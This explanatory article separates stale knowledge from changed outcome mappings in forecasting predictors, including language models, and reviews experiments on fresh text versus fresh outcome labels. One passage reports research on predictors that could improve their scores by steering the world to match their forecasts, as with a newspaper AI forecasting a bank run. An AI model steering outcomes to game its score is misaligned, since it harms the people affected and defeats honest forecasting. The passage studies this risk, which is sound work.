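# Missing facts and changed outcome mappings as reasons to update a predictor

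## Two ways a predictor goes out of date

A predictor takes in information and gives a probability for an outcome. Credit-scoring software that estimates the chance of a default is a predictor, and so is a language model asked how likely a ceasefire is by March. Nearly all predictors learn from past cases, and the world keeps changing after they stop learning. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long studied the resulting loss of accuracy, under names such as dataset shift and concept drift.

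A predictor can go out of date in two ways. It can lack recent facts. For example, a model whose training data end before a new president is elected may still name the old one as president. Or its facts can be current, but the relation it learned between facts and outcomes no longer holds. Both faults can produce badly wrong forecasts, but they need different repairs, and one repair may require training on events that the predictor's own forecasts helped shape.

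### The outcome mapping

Here, x stands for the inputs, which are all the information the predictor has when it makes a forecast, and y stands for the outcome, which is not yet known. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) give the example of a chemical plant, where x is a set of sensor readings at 2 p.m. on 2 January and y is the true quality of the product at that time. For a yes-or-no event, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

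The outcome mapping, p_t(y|x), is the true chance of each outcome y given the inputs x at time t. Loosely, it is the share of cases like x around time t in which y follows. The predictor has no direct access to this mapping, so it relies on an estimate, q(y|x), formed from cases before some date. Here, a forecast is right when q(y|x) matches p_t(y|x) on the day of the forecast. If the true chance of an event was 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 was right even if the event didn't happen.

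Two things can change over time, and a standard factorisation separates them:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y|x)

The joint distribution p_t(x, y) is the chance of meeting a case with inputs x and outcome y at time t. It is the product of p_t(x), which is how often each kind of case turns up, and p_t(y|x), the outcome mapping. Gama and colleagues define concept drift between two dates as a difference in the joint distribution, which means at least one of the two factors has changed. Input shift is a change in p_t(x) alone. Mapping drift is any change in p_t(y|x), whether or not p_t(x) changed too.

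Their example is a reader of real-estate news who is hunting for an apartment, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes aren't. When the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the same subjects stay relevant, which is input shift. When she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the stream of articles may look the same, but articles on holiday homes are now relevant and those on dwelling houses aren't, which is mapping drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) connects the distinction to statistical independence. There is no mapping drift when knowing the date adds no information about the outcome once the inputs are known.

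The older literature calls mapping drift "real concept drift", "concept shift" or "conditional change", and it calls input shift "covariate shift", "virtual drift" or "data drift". The meanings of these terms vary. For example, Gama and colleagues count at least four meanings of "virtual drift", which originally meant an apparent change caused by an incomplete description of the cases.

### A central bank and its interest rate

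For example, a predictor might estimate how likely a central bank is to raise interest rates at its next meeting, using only whether inflation is high or low. From past meetings, it has learned that the bank raises rates with probability 0.8 when inflation is high and 0.2 when inflation is low. These probabilities were correct for those meetings.

Suppose first that inflation, which used to be high before one meeting in ten, is now high before six in ten. The bank used to raise rates at 26% of meetings (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) and now raises them at 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The predictor doesn't need repair, because its estimates of 80% when inflation is high and 20% when it isn't are as accurate as before. It just uses the higher one more often. Input shift does harm when the new inputs are of a kind for which the predictor had little training data. A textbook chapter, *Environment and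 Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The definition of a cat hasn't changed, but the classifier had no drawings to learn from.

A predictor has stale knowledge when it lacks or misstates recent facts but the outcome mapping it learned still holds. Suppose a predictor has correctly learned to forecast 0.2 when inflation is low and 0.8 when it is high. If inflation has jumped from low to high since the predictor's latest figure, it will forecast 0.2 when the right forecast is 0.8. Giving it the current inflation figure would correct the forecast without retraining.

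Now suppose the inflation figure is current, but the bank has a new governor who raises rates only 40% of the time when inflation is high. The predictor still gives a rate rise a probability of 0.8, when the correct probability is 0.4. This is mapping drift, and another inflation report won't help because the predictor already has the correct figure.

If x̂ is the version of the inputs that the predictor has, its forecast is q(y|x̂). With stale knowledge, x̂ differs from x while q still agrees with p_t. With mapping drift, x̂ equals x but q no longer agrees with p_t. Both faults can occur at once, and correcting only one can then make the forecast worse. For example, a predictor that has missed both the jump in inflation and the change of governor gives 0.2 where 0.4 is right, an error of 0.2. If it is given only the inflation figure, its forecast rises to 0.8 and the error doubles.

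Stale knowledge and input shift both concern x, but input shift is a change in the world's mix of cases, whereas stale knowledge is an error in the predictor's record of a particular case. Knowledge can be stale without any input shift. If inflation switched between high and low as often as it always has, p_t(x) would stay the same, but a predictor using last quarter's figure would still go wrong after every switch. The earlier example of input shift involved no stale knowledge, because every figure was current.

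### Facts inside the model

Some of the relevant facts, such as the name of the finance minister, come from a language model's training rather than from what the user types in. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats such a fact as a function of time. A post has one holder between two dates and then another, and a model encodes the holders as of its training cutoff, the latest date in its training data. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the correct answer was Luis Enrique. They class this as "stale recall", a wrong answer that was once right, and distinguish it from names that the model made up.

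A model sometimes contains both the outdated fact and the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in which a model gives the outdated answer by default even though it can produce the newer one. Changing the internal activity of a single layer flipped the outdated answer in 72–85% of these cases. So stale knowledge includes newer facts that a model contains but doesn't give by default, as well as those it never received.

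Sources use the word "drift" differently. Elbadry and colleagues use "temporal drift" for a fact that has changed since training. *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution* (2026) defines drift as a change in the true distribution of the next word given the preceding text. On that definition a new coach in Paris is mapping drift, because the same opening words now have a different correct continuation. The definition is sound for a language model, where x is the preceding text and y is the next word. For a predictor of events, x includes facts such as the coach's name. The same change can therefore count as stale knowledge or as mapping drift, depending on what x includes. Even the example of the new governor could be reclassified as a case of missing facts if some variable left out of the inputs accounts for the bank's new behaviour.

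### What forecasters learned from the rate rises of 2022

Professional forecasters have faced something close to the governor case. In *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy*, Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2024) used a monthly survey in which forecasters give their interest-rate forecasts along with the inflation and growth they assume. They used the way the rate forecasts varied with the inflation forecasts to estimate how strongly forecasters thought the US Federal Reserve would respond to inflation. The estimated coefficient had been close to zero for many years and was still close to zero in September 2021, well into the inflation surge. It reached about one in 2023, after the Fed had started raising rates in March 2022. Bond prices show a similar change. Surprises in the core inflation figures hardly moved the two-year Treasury yield before the first rate rise, but afterwards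 a surprise of 0.1 percentage points moved it by almost 0.1 points.

Some of the error arose because the average forecaster expected inflation to fade. But that can't explain all of it. In December 2021 a quarter of forecasters expected inflation to average 3% or more over the next four quarters, and they too thought the Fed would do little about it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that forecasters were unsure of the Fed's rule and learned it from the rate rises.

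It is unclear whether the mapping changed here, because nobody observes the Fed's true rule directly. The rule may have been the same all along, and years of low inflation had given forecasters little chance to see it at work. But their estimate of the mapping was wrong, and the Fed's decisions corrected it after a year of startling inflation data had not. Forecasters faced a similar uncertainty in June 2026, when the Fed had a new chair, Kevin Warsh. Inflation was publicly known to be 4.2%, a three-year high, but UBS economist Jonathan Pingle wrote in a note quoted in ABC News' *All eyes turn to Fed chair Kevin Warsh and his first moves* (2026), "We do not really know what his policy views are."

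### Fresh text and resolved outcomes

The rate rises gave forecasters labels, in the machine learning sense. A resolved outcome label is the recorded result of an event, paired with the inputs available before it happened. Here, the input is high inflation and the result is that the bank raised rates. Fresh text means recent documents, used as training data or as input, without outcome labels attached. An inflation report is fresh text, and so is a news story about yesterday's rate decision on its own. The story provides a label only when someone pairs the decision with what a forecaster could have seen the day before.

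The predictor can learn from labels, but not from inflation reports, how often the bank raises rates under the new governor when inflation is high. Over ten meetings with high inflation, the bank raises rates at about four, and refitting to those meetings moves the estimate from 0.8 towards 0.4. Gama and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop of predicting, waiting for the true label and updating, and they note that the label may arrive late or never. A bank that meets eight times a year produces at most eight labels a year for high inflation, and fewer if inflation is sometimes low.

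Developers already train language models this way. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about real events. For each question, the model had only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate model with access to later news recorded what happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecast had assigned to the actual outcome. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Calibration error also halved, so the model partly learned how confident to be, and the gain may have little to do with drift. Turtel and colleagues assume the outcomes are independent of the model, which is reasonable for their data because the events had resolved before this training began. *Evolving with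 Open Worlds* (2026) describes a system that forecasts live events and retrains in rounds, each on a fresh batch that has just resolved. If people see and act on live forecasts like these, the outcomes may depend on the model.

The choice of update matters for safety because, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a system scored on events it can affect can improve its score either by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the worry that a public forecast can make itself true back to Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a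 bank run. Readers react to the forecast in such a way that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published, but the expected squared error is 0.24 at 0.6 and only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. The two extreme forecasts therefore score better than the middle one, and they score equally well even though the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that selecting a predictor by its errors after deployment creates pressure to steer the world. Their design bars any such feedback within a training run and admits later consequences only as ordinary observations in the data for a subsequent run. Learners do not always exploit an incentive of this kind. In Krueger and colleagues' small test problems, they did not exploit it under ordinary gradient training, but often did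 when an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners was added.

New text seems to be enough to fix stale knowledge, and using it doesn't require scoring past forecasts. Correcting mapping drift seems to require the outcomes of recent events, which the predictor's forecasts may have changed. Does keeping a predictor up to date ever force its developers to train it on outcomes it can influence, and if so, for which kind of staleness?

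## What fresh text repairs and what it leaves unrepaired

Developers can give a language model recent text by training it further on recent documents or by adding recent articles to its input when someone asks for a forecast. Either method can supply a missing fact. It is harder to tell whether either can correct a forecast after the outcome mapping has changed, because most experiments measure only how accuracy falls over time, and missing facts and changed mappings both make it fall.

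### Two routes for recent text

Developers call the first route continued pre-training. It resumes the exercise from which the model originally learned. For a document with the words w₁ to wₙ, the model gives a probability for each word given the words before it, and training adjusts the model to lower the total

−[log q(w₁) + log q(w₂|w₁) + … + log q(wₙ|w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The total loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that came next. Training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its answers to every question. After training on many articles about a central bank's new governor, the model will tend to give the new governor's name when someone asks who runs the bank.

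The second route, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the weights unchanged. A search program picks recent articles that resemble the question and adds them to the input. This brings x̂, the predictor's version of the inputs, closer to x, but it doesn't change q. In the central bank example, it would correct an old inflation figure but not the 0.8 that the predictor learned under the previous governor.

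An article might give a language model more than an inflation figure. A profile that describes the new governor as reluctant to raise rates is a reason to forecast below 0.8, though how far below depends on what the model has already learned about reluctant governors. Training text can also include outcomes. An article reporting that inflation was high and the bank left rates alone contains both an input and an outcome, and a model trained on many such articles may learn the new pattern. But nobody has matched those outcomes to what a forecaster could have known the day before, and some of the articles may report events that the predictor's own forecasts helped cause.

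Both routes work for plain facts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about law from after their training cutoffs. Without added text, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored between 0.08 and 0.11. With passages retrieved from a collection of statutes, scores on every measure were between 0.78 and 0.88. With ordinary web search, they were only 0.25 to 0.67, so the repair depends heavily on finding the right text.

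Newer training data also help. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events since 2015. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and then dropped, in line with the models' cutoffs. GPT-4.1, whose cutoff is nine months later than GPT-4o's, beat GPT-4o by 14 percentage points over all the events but by only 2 points on events before 2023. GPT-4.1 may also be better in other ways, but a general improvement should have shown up on the older events too.

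In both tests, some document already contained the answer. A forecaster has to give an answer before any document does.

### Daily Oracle

Daily Oracle is a set of forecasting questions that language models write from each day's news. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used 31,510 of these questions, based on articles from January 2020 to December 2024. For each day they chose six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR. GPT models then wrote true/false and multiple-choice questions about the events in those articles, as if they had not happened yet. One question is whether a US House committee will vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The article's publication date counts as the date the event resolved.

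Dai and colleagues put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. When the models had no articles to consult, their average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, about the same as random guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where random guessing gets 25%, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%.

The models then answered with five retrieved articles in their input, all published at least a day before the event resolved. In some runs, Dai and colleagues also set an earlier retrieval cutoff, excluding articles published after it. Recent articles helped some models. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, did better when the retrieval cutoff was closer to the event, and its accuracy dropped just after each cutoff. But accuracy still declined over the years, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the retrieved articles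 than without them.

Finally, the models received each question's source article, which contained the answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles than on earlier ones.

Dai and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge explains only part of the decline. They attribute the rest to outdated "internal representations", meaning that the models reflect how people used to write and what they used to write about, and recommend continued pre-training. The decline persists after the models receive the missing facts, which could be read as evidence for mapping drift.

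The result with the source article doesn't support that interpretation. When the input contains the answer, the right forecast for the correct option is close to 1 in both 2020 and 2024. The outcome mapping for these inputs has not changed, so a wrong answer means the predictor misread the input. Unfamiliar names and topics may make later articles harder to read, which would be input shift.

Memory may also explain part of the decline. Suppose a model reads 88% of articles correctly and, for events before its training cutoff, recalls the answer in half of the remaining cases. It will score 94% on those events and 88% on later ones, although it reads equally well in both periods.

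The same problem affects the scores without articles. A model trained on text up to 2023 may answer a question about 2021 by remembering what happened instead of forecasting it. Some questions don't require a forecast at all. One is how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse will cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4.23% per year before its April 2023 cutoff and 18.54% per year after it. This is what we would expect if the model remembered answers from before the cutoff and had to forecast later ones.

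More recent models show the same break. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts on Metaculus questions that had resolved before and after each model's cutoff. For the earlier questions, the models had instructions to ignore what they had learned. The Brier score, where lower is better, jumped by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at its cutoff of September 2024 and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at its cutoff of January 2025. If the world had become harder to predict at some point, both models should have worsened at the same date. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243), while the models went from 0.11 to 0.24. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the models showed little forecasting skill on questions whose answers they could not have memorized.

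### Other explanations for the decline

Daily Oracle counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and two of the eight models refused often. Mixtral-8x7B refused to answer 14% to 28% of questions when given no articles, and its true/false accuracy in 2024 was 36%, well below chance. Refusals inflate the average decline, but the other six models also got worse, with average true/false accuracy falling from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.2% in 2024. Dai and colleagues found that the downward trend remained when they excluded refusals.

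The models that wrote the questions are a second possible source of error. Dai and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to newer models in October 2024. The switch may have affected the final figures, but it can't explain the earlier decline. Claude's true/false accuracy, for example, had already fallen from 81% in 2020 to 74% in 2023.

GPT-3.5, which summarised the articles and filtered the questions until the switch, had a cutoff of September 2021. Accuracy began to fall faster for all the models at around that date. Dai and colleagues suspect that this is because training data contain too much text from before then. But the questions could also have changed once GPT-3.5 was processing articles about events after its cutoff.

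The way questions are written can affect whether models do worse on material from after their cutoffs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 problems based on theorems in recent mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did better on problems from after their cutoffs, by an average of 2.19 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection of papers, three models did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Having seen the text before helps a model fill in missing words, but mostly doesn't help it work out a theorem.

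Accuracy can also vary with a question's date for reasons unrelated to a cutoff. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that two versions of GPT-5.6 were more accurate on later questions about news from 2007 to 2020. The same models were less accurate on later questions in a test of which scientific paper cites which, covering 2012 to 2025.

For another forecasting benchmark, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025, *Introducing FORECAST*) collected 2,256 Metaculus questions and tested 13 models on events after their training cutoffs. Accuracy did not fall systematically as the events got further from the cutoff. Yuan and colleagues take this to show that forecasting depends on more than access to knowledge.

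That is weak evidence against Daily Oracle. The models ranged from GPT-2, with a 2017 cutoff, to a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, and many were near or below chance on yes/no questions, so they had little skill to lose on later events. Each model also answered only 145 to 401 yes/no questions, which is few for detecting a trend across several years. And because the events all fell after the cutoff, the comparison leaves out the change at the cutoff itself, where Daily Oracle found some of its sharpest drops.

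Dai and colleagues' own results give somewhat better reason for doubt. When they tried 12,438 true/false questions from forecasting sites, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. They blame poorly written questions, thin coverage before October 2022 and a changing mix of topics. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that the smooth decline in Daily Oracle depends partly on the kind of question it uses.

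Daily Oracle is good evidence that models lack knowledge of recent events, and perhaps that they read recent articles less well, but it provides very little evidence about mapping drift. To detect that, researchers would have to give a predictor accurate inputs from before each event and check whether the same inputs warranted different forecasts over time.

### Training on recent text

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tried the remedy that Dai and colleagues recommend. They further trained six open models with one to eight billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Most of the gain came from a selection of about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a larger, lower-quality selection added little. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle.

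Five of the six models improved on questions from after their original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight. OLMo-2 7B gained 0.09, while the smallest Llama model got slightly worse. General ability changed little, with average accuracy on 13 other benchmarks staying within 0.01 of the original for every model.

These averages combine many individual answers that improved with many that got worse. On true/false questions from after the cutoff, OLMo-2 7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. Across all training settings, a model lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. A developer who trains a predictor on the latest news therefore can't assume that its other knowledge will stay the same.

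Some of these questions were about events that the training pages could have covered. Öncel and colleagues therefore wrote another set of questions from pages published after all the training text. Five of the six models improved again, by an average of 0.028. Recent background knowledge may have helped them forecast later events, as repairing stale knowledge should.

But the models also gained 0.027 on questions from before their original cutoffs. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the many older pages that reappear in each new collection of web text. The gain on the newest events was barely larger, so the recency of the text may have contributed little to it. The updated models were compared with the originals, not with models given extra training on good older text, which might have produced part of the same improvement. Öncel and colleagues also reported the best of several training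 settings for each model, which tends to make the gain look larger.

The experiment included no predictor trained on recent outcomes, so it can show that recent text helps a little, but not how much of the remaining error recent outcome labels would remove.

### Refreshing text and labels separately

An older experiment did make that comparison. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) collected Reddit comments from March 2017 to February 2020. The task was to work out from a comment's words which of five political forums it came from, so the forum was the label.

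The experiment used BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. For each month there were a million unlabelled comments from two news forums and 20,000 labelled comments from the political forums, with another 5,000 political comments for testing. The unlabelled training comments came either from the same month as the test or from all 36 months, and so did the labelled ones. The amount of training data was the same either way.

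The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a forum's comments that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that forum. Random guessing would score 20.

| Unlabelled news comments | Labels from all months | Labels from the test month |
|---|---|---|
| From all months | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| From the test month | 43.81 | 46.12 |

Fresh text made BERT slightly better at predicting words. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it guesses blanked-out words, was 1.03% lower when the news comments came from the test month. But fresh text made no difference to the classification score, which was 43.81 with it and 43.84 without. Fresh labels raised the score to 46.02, and combining them with fresh text added only another 0.1.

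Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that many of the words BERT had learned to predict better were names in the news. Proper nouns made up less than 5% of the blanked-out words but accounted for 37% of the improvement. In October 2018, for example, the Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court, and his name appeared in 67 of that month's 5,000 test comments. It was used in all five forums, so recognising it did not help tell them apart.

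The political forums differed more in what their members thought of the news. When Donald Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, a commenter on one forum sympathized with Tillerson and a commenter on another insulted him. BERT could learn from the news forums who Tillerson was, but not which political forum's members were likely to take his side.

This is the clearest evidence that fresh text and fresh labels have different effects, but the comparison does not fully separate them. The labelled comments were also fresh text, and they came from the political forums themselves, while the unlabelled comments came from news forums. Röttger and Pierrehumbert did not test recent political comments with the labels removed, so some of the 2.2-point gain may come from exposure to how people on those forums were writing that month.

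The labels also came from the month of the test, and a forecaster never has those. In a version of the experiment without the news comments, labels from the test month improved F1 by 5.09% over labels spread across all the months. Labels from the month before improved it by only 1.11%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the older labels, because the model trained on all the months also used labels from after the test. Still, much of the benefit was lost when the labels were a month old, which is a serious problem for anyone whose labels arrive late.

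The experiment also doesn't establish that the outcome mapping changed. The same phrase may have moved from one forum to another, which would be mapping drift. Or members of a forum may have started using new phrases that BERT had never seen with a label, which would be input shift. Fresh labels would help in both cases.

### New labels and guessed labels

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, chose tasks in which the correct label shouldn't depend on the date. An angry review from 2003, for example, is still a negative review in 2018. The tasks included finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets from 2014 to 2019, telling positive from negative Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018, and sorting New York Times articles from 1987 to 2004 by subject, such as sport or business. The mapping from text to label is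 less certain to stay fixed for newspaper subjects, since editors can change how they file a story.

They split each collection into periods, trained a model on labels from the oldest one, and compared three ways of adapting it to later periods. The most expensive was to train on new labels, which came from people for the tweets and from the star ratings and the newspaper's records for the other two collections. In the second method, they trained the model on the new text without labels and then on the old labelled examples. In the third, called self-labelling, they used the old model to predict labels for the new text and trained a new model on those predictions and the old labels.

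The table gives the average gain in F1 points over the model trained only on the oldest labels.

| Method | BERT: tweets | BERT: reviews | BERT: news | RoBERTa: tweets | RoBERTa: reviews | RoBERTa: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | 1.14 | 4.70 | 9.37 | 1.39 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| Further pre-training on new text | 0.84 | 1.43 | −0.01 | −0.84 | 0.25 | −1.34 |
| Self-labelling | 2.27 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

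Further pre-training had mixed results in Agarwal and Nenkova's experiments, though they judged it unsuitable for keeping models current. It helped BERT on tweets and reviews, made no difference to it on news, and made RoBERTa, a similar model with more training data, worse at finding names in tweets. They also used very little new text, only 2,000 tweets for each year. Öncel and colleagues had billions of tokens and chose the training settings with care, so the failure in 2021 is weak evidence of what further pre-training can do now.

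Self-labelling helped in every case. On the tweets it beat the new human labels, but the comparison was uneven because the self-labelled model trained on the old labels as well as the new text. A model trained on both the old and new human labels did at least as well as the self-labelled one. On reviews and news, real labels were far better than the model's own guesses.

When the mapping is stable, self-labelling works because the old model's guesses are mostly correct and let the new model train on recent vocabulary, even though they contain no new information about the right answers. *TARDIS* (2025) reduced time-related errors in small text classifiers without even fine-tuning them, by adjusting their internal activity.

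Self-labelling would fail in the case of the new governor. Suppose the old predictor labels ten recent meetings at which inflation was high. It would label about eight of them as rate rises, because it learned a probability of 0.8, and a new predictor trained on those labels would learn 0.8 again. In fact, about four of the meetings would have ended in a rise. The labels can't correct the predictor because they come from the outdated mapping. This is one case of a general limit on what can be learned from inputs alone.

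New labels can improve a predictor even when there is no mapping drift. The gains from new labels were largest for newspaper subjects, at 9.37 points for BERT, in an experiment designed so that the right answer would not change. The labels may help by training the predictor on new kinds of input. If a developer retrains on recent outcomes and the forecasts improve, that doesn't prove that the mapping had changed, or that outcomes were the only possible repair.

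### What tests on current models show

The Reddit and newspaper experiments tested models that are tiny by present standards on simple classification tasks. Current language models can process a long article, reason about it, and sometimes infer a new pattern from a few examples in their input, so they might benefit more from fresh text than BERT did.

The closest evidence so far comes from Thomas and colleagues, who wanted to see how much web text changes. They trained a small model from scratch on each year's pages and tested it on the other years. The models predicted words best in years close to their own, and did worse on later years than on earlier ones. This supports Dai and colleagues' suspicion that old training text in itself makes a model predict worse, apart from any particular missing fact.

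They then further trained existing models on 1.6 million tokens of medical abstracts or scientific preprints from a single year and measured performance on the following year. Training on the most recent year was always best for the medical abstracts, but it was best in only 12 of 18 comparisons for the preprints.

In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of training on recent labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to identify the type of programming flaw behind a reported security vulnerability. The training set was a fixed number of expert-labelled reports, taken either from the latest year or from all earlier years. Training on the latest year's reports raised accuracy on the next year's by 2.63 percentage points on average. These labels came from before the test period, as a working predictor's would, unlike Röttger and Pierrehumbert's.

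These results agree with the older ones, but they don't show which kind of refreshing matters more. The text experiment used medical abstracts and preprints, while the label experiment used security reports, so the gains aren't comparable. The recent security reports also supplied recent text along with the labels, which is the same difficulty as with the Reddit comments. In a 2022 comparison by Luu and colleagues, mentioned by Öncel and colleagues, further pre-training recovered only a fraction of what training on labels from the target period achieved, but that comparison also predates current models.

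No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to refresh text and labels independently on the same task with a current model. Such an experiment would need at least four versions of one model, one for each combination of old or recent text with old or recent outcomes, and all four would have to forecast events later than anything in their training data. A fifth version, trained on recent questions with the outcomes removed, would separate the value of the labels from the value of the text that comes with them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that developers' stated cutoff dates can be wrong by months or even years, so the researchers would also need to check the original model's cutoff themselves.

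## Why inputs alone cannot reveal a changed mapping

Developers often have many recent inputs but few recent outcomes. A lender sees each loan application on the day it arrives, but may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. If the outcome mapping changes and the inputs don't, no method can detect the change from inputs alone, as a short proof shows. Inputs can reveal a changed mapping only under some further assumption about how the world changed.

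### Two worlds with the same inputs

In the central bank example, suppose inflation is high before half of the bank's meetings. In world A, the old governor is still in charge, and the bank raises rates with probability 0.8 when inflation is high. In world B, the new governor has taken over, and that probability is 0.4. When inflation is low, the probability of a raise is 0.2 in both worlds. The change of governor hasn't affected inflation, so p(x) is the same in both.

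An analyst who wants to know which world this is records the inflation reading before each of n meetings, but not the bank's decisions. From the readings x₁ to xₙ the analyst calculates some number T, and raises an alarm if T is above a threshold c. T could be the predictor's average forecast, its average confidence or how often two predictors disagree, since all of these depend only on the inputs. If the readings are independent, the chance of an alarm is

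P(alarm) = Σ p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of readings that puts T above c. The formula contains p(x) but not p(y|x), so the chance of an alarm is the same in both worlds. If the analyst sets the threshold to give a false alarm 5% of the time in world A, the alarm will also sound 5% of the time in world B. An alarm that went off at random would do as well.

Recording a million meetings wouldn't help, because the argument holds for any n. The readings don't have to be independent either, as long as each sequence of readings has the same probability in both worlds. Meetings from before the change whose decisions are known don't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

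A predictor that can't detect the change from its inputs can't use them to correct its forecast. Let r be any estimate of the chance of a rise when inflation is high, calculated from the same information. r has the same distribution in both worlds, and its distances from 0.8 and 0.4 add up to at least 0.4, so its average error must be at least 0.2 in one of the worlds. Always answering 0.6 gives an error of 0.2 in both, which is the lowest error any estimate can guarantee. This is why the old predictor's guessed labels could not correct its 0.8.

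Inputs alone also cannot show how much accuracy a predictor has lost. A predictor that expects a rise whenever inflation is high is right at 80% of those meetings in world A and 40% in world B. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. Even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs, one can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if those facts leave a single possible outcome mapping. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best predictor.

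Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran the two-worlds comparison on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then used four monitors to track its inputs and scores for each year to 2018. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013, and left the applications unchanged. The reversals did not change any monitor's readings in any year. They could not have done so, because the monitors never use outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the software.

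### A mistaken citation

Solozobov gives a brief version of the proof, then cites Hallberg Szabadváry's *Conformal Blindness* (2026) for a formal account of changes that preserve the inputs but alter the outcome mapping. But the example in that note drastically alters the inputs and preserves the mapping.

In the example, x and y follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so the best forecast of y is x/2. When the means jump to 20 for x and 10 for y, the best forecast is still x/2, with the same spread around it. A monitor that scores each pair (x, y) by how likely y was given x therefore detects no change. The forecaster's beliefs are wrong, Hallberg Szabadváry writes, but "only in those respects that are irrelevant to her predictions". Anyone looking at the inputs would notice the change immediately, since x has moved by 20 standard deviations.

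The note also includes a smaller jump, to means of 2 and 2. This jump changes the mapping, since the best forecast is now x/2 + 1, and the same monitor's evidence of a change grows beyond 10²⁵⁵. That monitor uses outcome labels as well as inputs. The note's definition of a hidden change covers some changes to the mapping, but it describes what one kind of monitor fails to detect even with labels, so the result of Garg and colleagues is a better reference for the limit on monitors without labels.

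### What the proof assumes

The two-worlds proof assumes that the mapping can change in any way, so knowing p(x) rules out no value of p(y|x). It also assumes that the inputs carry no trace of the change.

The second assumption is often false for a language model that reads the news. Articles about the new governor appear only in world B, so a monitor could tell the worlds apart, as it could if someone added the governor's name to the inputs. But the articles alone, like the profile of a reluctant governor, don't give the figure of 0.4.

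### When only the base rate changes

If we drop the first assumption, we can sometimes correct the predictor without new labels. In a base-rate shift, also called label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. In symbols, p(y) changes and p(x|y) doesn't.

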